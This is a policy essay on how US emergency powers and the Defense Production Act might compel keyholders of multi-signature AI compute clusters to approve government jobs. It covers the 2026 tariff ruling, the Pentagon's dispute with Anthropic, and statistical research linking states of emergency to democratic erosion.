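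Jackson had been the chief American prosecutor at Nuremberg, and his opinion discussed Article 48. He observed that Weimar governments of every political persuasion had found the article tempting. He also warned that emergency powers tend to "kindle emergencies". *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) opens with that line and calls on Congress and the courts to rein in Trump's use of emergency powers.

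### The 2026 ruling on tariffs

Early in 2025 Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits, and used IEEPA to put tariffs on imports. The tariffs for the drug emergency started at 25 per cent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and 10 per cent on most Chinese goods. Those for the trade emergency were at least 10 per cent on goods from every trading partner. He then changed the rates repeatedly, and the total on most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent. A group of small businesses and twelve states sued.

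On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government's case depended on two words in the statute, "regulate" and "importation". Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a tariff is a tax, that the constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and that none of IEEPA's nine verbs refers to raising revenue. The statute also covers exports, which the constitution forbids anyone to tax, so the government's reading would have made part of it unconstitutional. No earlier president had claimed the power to impose tariffs under IEEPA in the statute's almost fifty years.

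Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented. The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda* quotes his objection that everyone in the case accepted that the president could ban all imports from a country, a harsher step than taxing them.

IEEPA never mentions tariffs, but it does contain the words "direct and compel", so keyholders challenging an unlock order could not repeat the importers' argument. They would get more help from a part of the opinion that only Roberts and two other justices joined. Those three thought that a president who claims a power of great economic and political importance must point to clear authorisation from Congress, even under an emergency statute. Commandeering the country's largest AI cluster would seem to be such a power. But three other justices in the majority thought the ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the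 case, so the stricter rule lacks majority support.

### What courts will and will not review

The tariff case raised the questions of whether there was an emergency and whether IEEPA allowed tariffs in response to one. The government argued that no court could review a declaration of emergency. The justices didn't need to decide whether courts could, because IEEPA didn't allow the tariffs even if the emergencies were real. Trump renewed the emergency over trade deficits on 24 March 2026, about a month after losing the case.

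Courts have mostly been reluctant to second-guess a president's finding that the country is in danger, since he has the intelligence reports and Congress left "emergency" undefined. They are much more willing to decide whether a statute authorizes his actions. In two disputes in 2020, courts ruled against the government without needing to find that there was no emergency. Two federal judges blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok because IEEPA protects the exchange of information and personal communications, and a federal appeals court held that Trump's border wall was not the kind of military construction covered by the emergency statute he had used.

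A keyholder's lawyer should therefore argue mainly that the order goes beyond what the statute allows, and spend little time arguing that the emergency is false. That argument can succeed in the United States, as it could not in India in 1976, but success may come late. The steel companies got their ruling in 55 days, but the broad trade tariffs lasted from April 2025 until February 2026. Lower courts had ruled against the tariffs but paused their own rulings during the appeals (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A ten-month delay would do more lasting harm if the order were for surveillance by an AI system, because the government cannot undo surveillance the way it can refund a tariff.

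### Emergencies over AI in 2026

The Brennan Center's list, which runs to June 2026, includes no emergency declared over AI itself. The two declarations it lists for 2026 concern Venezuelan oil revenue and Cuba. The closest match is Biden's August 2023 declaration, which restricts American investment in sensitive technologies, including AI, in "countries of concern".

Senator Bernie Sanders called AI "a national emergency" in a Senate speech (The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"*), but the speech did not activate any emergency powers. He wanted Congress to pass safeguards and has proposed a moratorium on new data centres, which is nearly the opposite of giving the president access to more compute.

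On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order called "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". The order, which the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints in full, is mostly about terminology rather than new powers over the industry. Federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence". For now the new term has the same legal definition as the old one, and the president's science adviser has sixty days to propose a new definition for Congress to enact.

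The order cites only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". It declares no emergency, names no emergency statute and places no duty on companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence' is 'the enemy'*, likewise reports that the order binds only agencies. An official who cited the order in an unlock order would have no legal basis. A new definition could matter later if Congress put it into a statute that granted powers.

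*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the administration announced an accord with the industry on the same day, and that the vice president said he would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official and member of the force, later vowed in an interview for The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* to use executive tools, including export controls, against companies that did not cooperate with the government.

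Export controls once depended on emergency declarations when the ordinary statute lapsed, and the Brennan Center lists six made for this purpose between 1983 and 2001. Congress gave the controls a permanent legal basis in 2018, so Michael's threat needs no declaration. The controls can stop a company from selling chips or services abroad, but they cannot make it run a job. A company with many foreign customers might still sign to avoid them, and a keyholder who checked the order would find no emergency power cited.

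## The Defense Production Act: compulsion without a declared emergency

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets an American president make companies accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's, and redirect scarce goods and services. He doesn't have to declare an emergency first. Congress passed the Act early in the Korean War, when the government needed steel and aluminium for weapons. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic, an AI company that restricted what the military could do with its models. A keyholder who was suspicious only of emergency powers would have seen nothing unusual in such an order.

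### Three powers in Title I

The Act's strongest powers are in the first subsection of Title I, which the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* prints as section 4511(a) of title 50. It gives the president three powers:

1. He can require a company to perform a contract that he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" before its other contracts.
2. To secure that priority, he can require anyone he finds capable of doing the work to accept the contract in the first place.
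3. He can allocate materials, services and facilities in whatever way, and on whatever conditions, he thinks the national defence needs.

Officials routinely use the priority power, including for software and IT services. For a cloud company, it moves the government's jobs to the front of the queue without changing the product. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls this power well established and the other two largely untested. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, found that the government had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when it rationed copper and aluminium between military and civilian uses.

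The first two powers do not cover contracts of employment. The government could send a rated order, which a company must perform ahead of its other orders, to an auditing firm that holds a key, but it could not use one to make an engineer stay in a job that includes signing.

### A finding about national defence

Title I requires a judgement that the contract serves the national defence, but it does not require an emergency. The Act defines national defence to include energy production, homeland security, space, stockpiling and the protection of critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the system for most industrial goods, wrote in *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) that its rules apply "under emergency and non-emergency conditions".

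The secretary of defence, energy or homeland security decides in writing that a programme deserves support, and agencies can then place rated orders for it. Neither Congress nor a court has to agree. Homeland security includes preventing terrorist attacks and reducing the country's vulnerability to them, so a secretary could probably describe a large domestic surveillance project in those terms.

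The Act's best-known recent use came during a declared emergency, but Title I would have allowed the same order without one. In March 2020, two weeks after declaring an emergency over the coronavirus, Donald Trump told his health secretary to use the Act to make General Motors accept and prioritise contracts for ventilators. In April the health department signed a contract worth about $489 million with the company for 30,000 ventilators. General Motors had never sold ventilators, but it was already preparing to build them with a specialist manufacturer and did not resist, so no court decided whether the government could force a carmaker to produce medical equipment.

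Joe Biden's use of the Act for AI was much milder. His executive order of October 2023 relied on Title VII, which lets the government gather information. It required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training runs, their safety tests and how they protected the model weights, which are the numbers produced by training and needed to run a copy of the model. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after Republicans attacked the reporting duty as overreach.

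A government cannot use a Title VII demand to unlock a cluster, but the demand could help it prepare to do so. A questionnaire about the cluster's security might reveal who the keyholders are and how many signatures the chips require.

### A rated order arrives

Suppose a cloud company runs a cluster of 100,000 AI chips under a 3-of-5 rule. The company holds one key, and the others belong to a federal regulator, an auditing firm, a university and an international agency. The Defense Department sends the company an order that requires it to provide the use of 80,000 chips for sixty days and to approve the job.

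The company's lawyers would first check whether the document is a rated order at all. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, it needs four things:

- a priority rating, such as DO-A7, in which DO gives the level of priority and A7 identifies the programme, here defence electronics and communications equipment;
- a delivery date, for which "immediately" or "as soon as possible" will not do;
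- the signature of someone authorised to place rated orders;
- a statement that the order is certified for national defence use and that the recipient must follow the regulations.

The company can't learn from any of these what the job is for. The programme symbol comes closest to giving a purpose, but it covers everything from radar sets to radios.

There are two levels of rating. DO orders take precedence over all unrated orders, and DX orders take precedence over both. Suppose commercial customers have booked 70,000 of the chips and earlier DO orders take up the other 30,000. The company can't refuse a new DO order on the grounds that it conflicts with unrated work, so it has to displace the commercial customers. That frees only 70,000 chips, so the company must reject a DO order for delivery of 80,000 on the requested date and offer the earliest date it can manage. A DX order for 80,000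 would also displace 10,000 chips' worth of the earlier DO work.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) gives a company fifteen working days to accept or reject a DO-rated order and ten for a DX-rated order. A company that rejects an order must give its reasons in writing. An agency can demand a faster answer if it places the order for emergency preparedness, needs quick action and says so in the order. It must then allow at least six hours if a disaster has already happened, or twelve if one is imminent. Disasters include man-made events, and the regulations do not require a presidential declaration.

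Kartonpack's managers in Hungary had twelve minutes. Three weeks is enough time to call a board meeting, hire lawyers and ask a judge for help before signing anything, but six hours probably is not.

### Lawful reasons to refuse

A company must accept every rated order unless one of the exceptions in the regulations applies. Apart from an impossible delivery date, which obliges it to refuse, it may refuse an order if:

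1. the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment;
2. it does not supply the item or perform the service;
3. it makes the item or provides the service only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years;
4. the buyer, unless it is the federal government, makes the item or performs the service itself;
5. accepting would break another order or regulation that the Commerce Department issued under the same laws.

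Even under the third exception, a company that has sold some of an item in the past two years must accept rated orders up to the amount it sold, according to a copy of the rules on the website of FEMA, the federal disaster agency.

That limit could matter to an AI developer with its own cluster. If the developer has rented out a tenth of its capacity and used the rest only to train its own models, the government can claim only a tenth under a rated order. If it has rented out none, it can refuse the order altogether.

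The five accepted reasons for refusing a job do not include doubts about the government's motives, a belief that the job is illegal, or a court case about the officials who ordered it. All five apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", and the Commerce secretary works for the president, so the administration can withdraw the right to refuse.

The ban on discrimination is a more direct problem for keyholder rules. A company may not treat rated orders worse than comparable unrated ones, for instance by charging more or imposing different terms. A keyholder that puts every job through the same review can plausibly say it treats rated orders equally. But if its rules set a stricter test or a longer hold only for government orders, the government could make a good case that this is discrimination. American keyholders that want to scrutinize rated orders more closely might therefore have to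 apply the same scrutiny to every order, or persuade Congress to add an exception to the law.

### Is an approval a service?

The cloud company undoubtedly sells compute. Whether it also sells approvals decides how far a rated order reaches.

The government would first argue that signing meets the regulations' definition of a service, which includes "any effort that is needed for or incidental to" the use of an industrial resource. On this view, a cluster is an industrial resource, and signing is needed for its use because the chips will not start without signatures. The company also signs for other customers every week, so the government would treat its signature as another step in delivering the compute, like switching on the power.

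The company's best answer is that it performs a review, and a review can end in refusal. A rated order could make an auditing firm audit the Defense Department's contractor before its other clients, but nobody would think the order obliged the firm to approve the accounts. Similarly, the government could require a keyholder to review the government's job first. The company could still refuse to supply a guaranteed approval under the second exception, because no customer has ever received one.

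This argument is probably stronger for the auditing firm and the university than for the cloud company. They have no commercial interest in the compute, and their only role is to review jobs. The cloud company earns money when jobs run. If it has approved every paying customer's job for years, a judge may doubt that its review was more than a formality. Keyholders would strengthen their position by recording the reasons for each decision and refusing jobs that fail their tests, starting long before any government order.

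The job needs three signatures, and the company can provide only one, but the regulations might let the government demand the other two as well. A company that receives a rated order must place rated orders with its own suppliers for anything it needs to fill that order. If the cloud company pays the auditing firm and the university to act as keyholders, the government could call them suppliers. The company would then have to pass the order on to them, so one order from the Defense Department could lead to demands for all three signatures. The government would have a harder time calling the keyholders suppliers if a statute appointed them and a separate fund paid them. The international agency would also have whatever immunity its host country has granted it.

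An order to hand over a key should be easier to resist. The regulations count technical information as "materials" when it is ancillary to the use of a product, and a key might qualify. But a keyholder has never sold its key to anyone, so the key falls within the exception for items the keyholder does not supply.

### Penalties, protection and the way to court

Wilfully disobeying Title I or its regulations is a crime. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Violations, penalties, and remedies* (2020) sets the maximum penalty at a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both, compared with twenty years in prison for defying an IEEPA order. The fine is trivial for a large cloud company, but its directors would take the prison term seriously. A company that rejected an order in writing, within the deadline and for one of the listed reasons, could argue that it had tried to follow the law and so had not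 broken it wilfully.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the government can also ask a court for an injunction to enforce an order. An injunction is more dangerous to a company that refuses, because a judge can fine it for contempt every day until it complies. But the government would first have to defend the order before that judge, and the company could make its case without having signed.

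Section 707 of the Act shields companies that obey an order from damages and penalties for anything that results directly or indirectly from complying, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In 1976 a federal appeals court overturned a verdict of about $24.5 million that Eastern Air Lines had won against McDonnell Douglas for delivering airliners late. McDonnell Douglas had put military work first during the Vietnam War, and the court held that even informal government requests for priority could excuse the delays.

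Section 707 shields companies from lawsuits for following orders under the Act, because few would give the army priority if every displaced customer could sue them. Cautious lawyers will advise keyholders to sign. A keyholder that signs an unlawful order can claim the Act's protection against anyone harmed by the job, including people whose calls an AI system has searched, but one that refuses a lawful order risks prosecution.

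A company can ask the Commerce Department for an exception and appeal if the department refuses. The company must normally comply while it waits for a decision. The appeal goes to another official in the same department, so only a court can review the case independently. Rozenshtein, following the lawyer Charlie Bullock, expects an objecting company to comply under protest and immediately seek a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days.

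A steel company that complies under protest can get its mills back if it wins, but a keyholder's signature starts a job that may finish before the hearing. A keyholder would therefore do better to seek the restraining order first, and to answer the order to sign at the end of its ten or fifteen working days. The judge would treat a Title I order more favourably than Truman's seizure of the steel mills, which had no statute behind it, because Congress has plainly authorised some compulsion here. The parties would mostly argue about how much it has authorised.

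### Allocation: the closest thing to an unlock order

If a rated order is not enough, the government can use allocation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation Actions* describes three types of order. A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for rated orders that have not arrived yet. An allotment caps how much of something anyone may use for a given purpose. A directive requires a person to take or stop certain actions, and can divert services or facilities from one purpose to another.

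A directive to a keyholder might read, "Approve the following job by 1 March." The grounds for refusing a rated order do not apply to allocation orders such as this one. The recipient must comply, and if it cannot do so fully, it must explain why and do as much as it can.

Under the regulations, the Commerce Department can allocate only if supply is too short for priority orders to meet the need, or if priority orders would severely disrupt the civilian economy for a long time. It must first write a plan that describes the shortage, names the sources it will draw on and estimates the effect on civilians. The allocation order must have start and end dates. The department must also spread the burden fairly among suppliers, without making anyone give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market.

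These conditions would hinder a government that wanted one particular cluster for a secret purpose. A plan leaves a record that a judge can ask to see, and a directive that singled out one company would be hard to reconcile with the fairness rule. But if that company owned the only cluster large enough for the job, officials could claim that the shortage was real and that only that company could fill it. Most of the limits are in regulations that the Commerce Department wrote and can amend. The statute itself lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary.

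The government has since revived the power Baker described, which had been almost dormant for seventy years. On 30 July 2026 Trump found that certain recoverable minerals were scarce and essential to national defence. A week later the Commerce Department published a directive on tungsten waste and black mass, which is shredded battery scrap. The law firm Baker McKenzie told its clients that, from 27 August, American sellers had to reserve all their monthly sales for American buyers unless they obtained an exception. According to another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), the rule lasts a year and the department can extend it. Trump did not have to declare an emergency for this either.

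The scrap rule controls who may buy, not how sellers run their businesses, so it is quite different from ordering an auditor to sign. But it shows that an administration can issue a binding allocation order a week after a presidential finding, with the order taking effect three weeks later.

| Demand | Rated order | Allocation order |
|---|---|---|
| Unlock a job | Only if approving it is a service the keyholder performs | Arguable if compute is scarce |
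| Hand over keys | Weak, since nobody sells keys | Weak |
| Give the state priority | Yes | Yes |
| Drop limits on use | Weak unless Commerce overrides the company's regular terms | Arguable |
| Replace the keyholders | No | No |
| Surrender the facility | No, but the state can fill it with its own jobs | Can divert its use, cannot take ownership |

The Act once covered the last demand, because its original Title II allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953.

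### The threat against Anthropic

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon banned the use of its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and warned that he would invoke the Act if the company did not agree by that Friday. He did not say which part of the Act he meant, but only Title I could have forced the company to supply its model on the government's terms.

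The government demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on how Claude could be used, and both sides had a respectable case. The government could argue that Claude without the restrictions is the same model, with the same weights and abilities, sold under different terms. It could then rely on the allocation power, which has broad language about conditions. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of the service it sells, that no customer gets Claude without them, and that the government was therefore demanding a new product.

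The regulations gave Anthropic some support, because they let a company refuse a buyer who rejects its regular terms, or an order for a service it does not perform, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Federal agencies have interpreted the Act as letting the government make companies accept orders for things they do not normally make, but Baker thought Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant that. Anthropic could also have pointed to the tariff ruling four days before the meeting, in which three justices demanded clear authorisation from Congress. Bullock thought neither side had a "slam dunk", and Rozenshtein thought the broad allocation language slightly favoured the government.

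If Hegseth had demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safety training, his case would have been weaker, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Rozenshtein compares this with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple to help because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. But the FBI had relied on a general statute about court orders, whereas the Defense Production Act exists to compel companies. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if decisions about how a model behaves count as expression, a question no court has settled.

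The two versions of the demand correspond to two ways a keyholder can limit its approval, by contract or by technical design. The government can easily describe a contractual condition, such as a promise not to identify protesters, as a term of sale, which makes it easier to remove under the Act's allocation power. Removing a condition built into the model or the chips takes new technical work, and it is less clear that the Act can compel that work. Keyholders who care about a limit should therefore want it in the model or the chips as well as in the contract.

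Anthropic refused, and Hegseth did not carry out the threat. On the day of the deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might expose the military to sabotage or spying. Rozenshtein had already noted that such a designation fit poorly with the threat, because a supplier can hardly be both a danger to the military and so essential that the government must compel it to sell.

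The designation did not rest on a declared emergency. Anthropic challenged it, and in late March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco provisionally blocked it, finding that the government had probably been punishing the company for its public criticism. But in April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation, made under a different statute, while it considered Anthropic's challenge.

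Although blacklisting a supplier cannot force it to sign anything, it can deprive the company of government contracts and scare off customers who work for the military. The next company threatened will have seen this happen. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work as well. A k-of-n scheme depends on enough keyholders refusing together, and in this dispute one company refused largely alone.

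### A reported plan to use the Act against Nvidia's board

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, resigned on 12 November 2026 over his personal conduct, and the board reinstated him eleven days later. The Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg and others had discussed threatening Nvidia's board with the Defense Production Act to get Huang back. *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's response that these conversations "never happened" and reports its denial that either man had proposed such a threat. The denial also covered Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had threatened uncooperative AI companies with export controls.

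The public evidence does not settle who is right about the alleged use of the Act. The administration clearly wanted Huang back, since Trump said publicly that he had been in touch with the board and had "convinced them".

Title I does not let a president choose a company's chief executive, but the reported threat could still put pressure on a board to replace one. An unnamed official told the Post that the law could force Nvidia to move more of its production to military projects, which would cut into its profits. A board that believed this might replace its chief executive to avoid those orders. An official could use the same method against keyholders, hinting at rated orders that would fill an institution's computers for a year in order to get a hostile university president or auditor replaced.

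Such a threat involves no order, so a rule about the legal basis of orders would never apply to it. Keyholders could instead agree to publish every contact from an official about a pending decision. That would at least make quiet pressure riskier for the people applying it, unless the contact was classified.

### Will the Act remain in force?

Most of the Act's powers are due to expire after 11 December 2026, the day the government's stopgap funding also runs out. The deadline was 30 September when the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) described it in August. At the beginning of December the Act was still in force and Congress had not agreed what would come next. The White House had asked for another stopgap to last until 31 March, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). Title I will lapse after 11 December unless Congress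 passes a law that covers the Act.

Congress has renewed the Act many times since 1950, usually with support from both parties, so a permanent lapse seems unlikely. If it did lapse, the government would still have an older power under Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, which lets the president place priority orders for articles and materials that Congress has authorised for the armed forces. If a company refuses, the president can take possession of its plant and run it. This power does not expire or depend on a declared emergency. It covers goods rather than services, so the government could more easily use it to get chips from a factory than to run a job on a cluster.

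A longer-term renewal, H.R. 7688, is pending in the House of Representatives. It would extend the Act for five years, to September 2031. Warren Davidson, a Republican, introduced it with members of both parties on 25 February 2026, the day after Hegseth met Amodei. The Financial Services Committee approved it in April by 41 votes to none.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would let a president invoke Title I only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Almost all Title I orders would then be emergency orders, and a keyholder rule based on declarations would apply to them.

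The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) is narrower. It adds the emergency condition to subsection (b) of section 101, which covers only control of "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". The three main powers are in subsection (a), where the bill only deletes the words "or appropriate". A president would then have to consider an order necessary to the national defence, but even without an emergency could still demand priority, compel a company to accept a contract, and allocate services or facilities. The bill would affect measures like the scrap rule, but probably not an order for time on a cluster, which is a service.

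Even where the condition applied, it might not be hard to meet. The bill does not require a new emergency, so Trump could presumably cite the energy emergency he declared in 2025 to justify a rule on battery scrap. A new one-year limit on controlling the civilian market, which a president could extend by up to 180 days, would probably restrain him more.

Two other clauses matter more to keyholders. One would raise the maximum fine for disobeying Title I from $10,000 to $100,000. The other would let agencies waive or revise the relevant regulations to speed up purchases of critical technologies under Title I. If "critical technologies" includes advanced AI, an agency could waive the two protections a keyholder would rely on most, the fifteen-day reply period and the right to refuse a service that the company does not perform.

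## How strongly emergencies predict the erosion of democracy

Weimar Germany, Indira Gandhi's India and Orbán's Hungary are famous cases of leaders misusing emergency powers. They can't show how often emergencies end badly, because few people study emergencies that end on schedule, such as one declared for a flood. Measuring that requires comparing many democracies in years with and without an emergency. Lührmann and Rooney's *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), which they describe as the first test of the link, found that democracies were 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. They raised the figure to 75 per cent a year later. Either figure justifies only a modest change in a keyholder's estimate of the danger, and neither proves that the emergencies caused the erosion.

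### Sixty democracies, 1974 to 2016

Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney analysed data by country-year, meaning one country in one calendar year. They counted a country as being in a state of emergency if its government had declared one, and took the declarations from two sources. They measured the health of democracy with data from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project that collects the judgements of more than 3,000 country experts.

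Democratic decline, also called autocratization, means that a regime loses some of its democratic attributes. Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), an article for general readers, counts 54 substantial declines. Some were sudden, such as military coups, but in most an elected ruler gradually wore down the limits on his own power.

Poor or very unequal countries might declare more emergencies and also lose their democracies more often. Lührmann and Rooney therefore adjusted for economic development, inequality and other factors when they calculated the 59 per cent figure.

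They also reported that 86 per cent of the democratic declines that coincided with an emergency ended in collapse. This isn't the chance that an emergency ends a democracy, because it excludes emergencies during which democracy didn't decline. Without the matching figure for declines in years without an emergency, it also doesn't show that emergencies make a decline more likely to end in collapse.

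Declines are also rare. The sixty countries had fewer than 2,580 country-years of democracy over the 43 years, because some were not democracies throughout. If all 54 declines happened in these countries, a decline began in at least 2 per cent of those country-years. The increase of 59 or 75 per cent is relative to that low base.

### Why the figure rose from 59 to 75 per cent

The higher figure comes from *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney 2020), the second edition of the same working paper. Both editions cover sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016, so the rise doesn't reflect more countries or the pandemic emergencies of 2020. It must come from a change in coding or modelling, though the new abstract doesn't explain it. The estimate of added risk grew by more than a quarter between editions, which is a good reason not to treat either figure as precise.

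Lührmann and Rooney also changed how they described the result. In 2019 they compared emergencies to a fever, a possible symptom of a seriously ill democracy that might also speed up its decay. By 2020, when the journal Comparative Politics had accepted the paper, the abstract no longer made this comparison. It called the evidence a strong sign that emergencies bypass democratic processes in ways that might bring on decline. The earlier wording is closer to what a correlation can support.

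### What a declaration does to the odds

Suppose 1,000 country-years contain 30 declines, and emergencies cover 200 of those years. If an emergency multiplies the risk by 1.75, about 9 of the declines fall in the 200 emergency years and 21 in the other 800. If nothing else is known about a country, learning that an emergency is in force therefore raises its estimated risk for the year from 3 per cent to about 4.6 per cent.

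That multiplies the odds by about 1.5 rather than 1.75, because the original 3 per cent already included some emergency years. If b is the risk in a year without an emergency, r the factor by which an emergency multiplies it, and e the share of country-years under an emergency, then the average risk over all years is b(1 + (r − 1)e) and the risk under an emergency is rb. Dividing the emergency risk by the average gives r/(1 + (r − 1)e). This is a ratio of risks, but the ratio of odds is almost the same when decline is rare.

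The values of r come from Lührmann and Rooney's two editions. The share e is harder to determine because researchers disagree about how many countries declared emergencies. For 1996 to 2004, Bjørnskov and Voigt found 49 countries that had declared at least one, while an earlier study had found 35. The table therefore uses a range of values for e, from emergencies being unusual to being normal.

| Share of country-years under an emergency (e) | Odds multiplied by, if r = 1.59 | Odds multiplied by, if r = 1.75 |
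|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.50 | 1.63 |
| 0.2 | 1.42 | 1.52 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| 0.8 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

How common emergencies are matters more here than the difference between the two editions. In the last row a declaration carries no information, and that row already describes the United States. *Manufactured Emergencies*, an article in the Yale Law Journal, quotes one observer who called this "a constant state of emergency since 1979". An American keyholder learns nothing from an emergency being in force, and would have to look at which emergency an order cites and how recently it was declared.

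Even in the example where emergencies cover a fifth of all years, no decline begins in 191 of the 200 emergency years, and 21 of the 30 declines begin when no emergency is in force. A keyholder who relied on declarations alone would get many false alarms and miss most of the declines.

### When a crisis causes both

A crisis can cause a state of emergency and separately damage democracy. A banking collapse, for example, might lead a government to declare an emergency and voters to elect a would-be autocrat. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found that governments were more likely to declare emergencies over political turmoil during an economic crisis, which gives some support to the first of these two effects.

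A hypothetical example shows how much a shared cause could explain. In it, the risk of democratic decline is 6 per cent in a crisis year and 2 per cent in a calm one, whether or not the government declares an emergency. Governments declare emergencies in 60 per cent of crisis years and 10 per cent of calm years.

| Type of year | Country-years | Expected declines |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis, with an emergency | 120 | 7.2 |
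| Crisis, no emergency | 80 | 4.8 |
| Calm, with an emergency | 80 | 1.6 |
| Calm, no emergency | 720 | 14.4 |

The 200 years with an emergency contain 8.8 declines, a rate of 4.4 per cent, and the 800 years without one contain 19.2, a rate of 2.4 per cent. A researcher comparing the two groups would find democracies 83 per cent more likely to decline under an emergency, even though emergencies cause no declines in this example.

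Statistical controls can remove such an effect only if they reflect the crisis. Economic development and inequality, the two controls that Lührmann and Rooney mentioned to general readers, change slowly, so a country is about as rich and as unequal a month after a coup attempt as a month before. Adjusting for those two alone would leave most of the 83 per cent in place.

Errors in the data could instead make the estimate of r too low. The Israel Democracy Institute describes a Venezuelan law of 2000 that gave President Hugo Chávez lawmaking power, which he used to issue 49 decrees. The law worked much like an emergency power, but a dataset of declared emergencies might show no emergency that year. Errors like this usually make the two groups look more similar than they are.

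### When the decline comes first

Leaders who are already dismantling a democracy may declare emergencies because the powers suit their plans.

Turkey is Lührmann and Rooney's main example of how an emergency can destroy a democracy. After the failed coup of July 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government used emergency powers to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs. But Tortolini (2026), in *State of Emergency and Democratic Backsliding*, dates the start of Turkey's backsliding to 2011, which would mean the emergency accelerated a decline that was already well under way. Hungary's erosion likewise began in 2010, a decade before the pandemic.

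Annual data make the order of events hard to see. If a general seizes power in March and declares an emergency in April, both fall in the same country-year, so the emergency coincides in the data with a decline in democracy that it cannot have caused.

The United States may be producing a new case. Goitein argues that Donald Trump is the first president to manufacture emergencies to consolidate power and subvert democracy. If she is right about his motive, the emergencies result from his intentions as much as they cause any democratic erosion that follows.

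Lührmann and Rooney make a reasonable case that emergencies themselves also damage democracy. Most rulers now want to look democratic, and an emergency gives them extra powers and a public justification for them. Even if such a ruler later loses office, his successors have less reason to restore the old limits while they are trying to secure their own position. Erdoğan probably could not have dismissed so many people so quickly through ordinary procedures.

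A symptom can predict the erosion of democracy as well as a cause can, so a keyholder who sees only the emergency can use r whatever lies behind the emergency. But keyholders also follow the news. In the invented example, someone who already knows that the country is in crisis puts the risk at 6 per cent, and learning of an emergency doesn't change that estimate. The more a keyholder can observe directly, such as a disqualified prime minister or a dissolved parliament, the less a declaration is likely to improve the prediction.

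### Which emergencies lead to decline

About 90 per cent of constitutions have an emergency clause, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, so we learn very little about a country from the fact that it has one. Rooney (2019), in *Emergency powers in democratic states*, coded the formal emergency rules of every democracy from 1800 to 2012, which lets researchers compare the clauses themselves. A clause may even reduce repression. According to Bjørnskov and Voigt, a 1996 study by Davenport found that governments were less willing to use repression where the constitution mentioned martial law or a state of emergency. Perhaps a written procedure restrains a government that would otherwise improvise.

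The reason for the declaration seems to matter more. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. Emergencies declared over natural disasters were not associated with democratic decline, but those declared over domestic, man-made events were.

Natural disasters help test whether emergency powers cause democratic decline, because governments don't control when disasters happen. If emergency powers were enough to ruin a democracy, some decline should follow disaster emergencies too. A shared cause could most easily explain Peltz's result for man-made events, because riots and coup attempts threaten democracies directly as well as prompting emergencies. The comparison isn't perfect, since a government dealing with a flood probably takes narrower powers, for less time, than one dealing with an uprising.

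Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, are less reassuring about disasters than Peltz. They thought the most plausible explanation for one unexpected result was that governments use natural disasters as a pretext to increase their power. They also found that emergencies did more harm to basic human rights where governments could declare them easily. Their finding on disasters and Peltz's can both be true, because Bjørnskov and Voigt included autocracies and looked at rights and lives saved, whereas Peltz looked at democracy in countries where it was well established.

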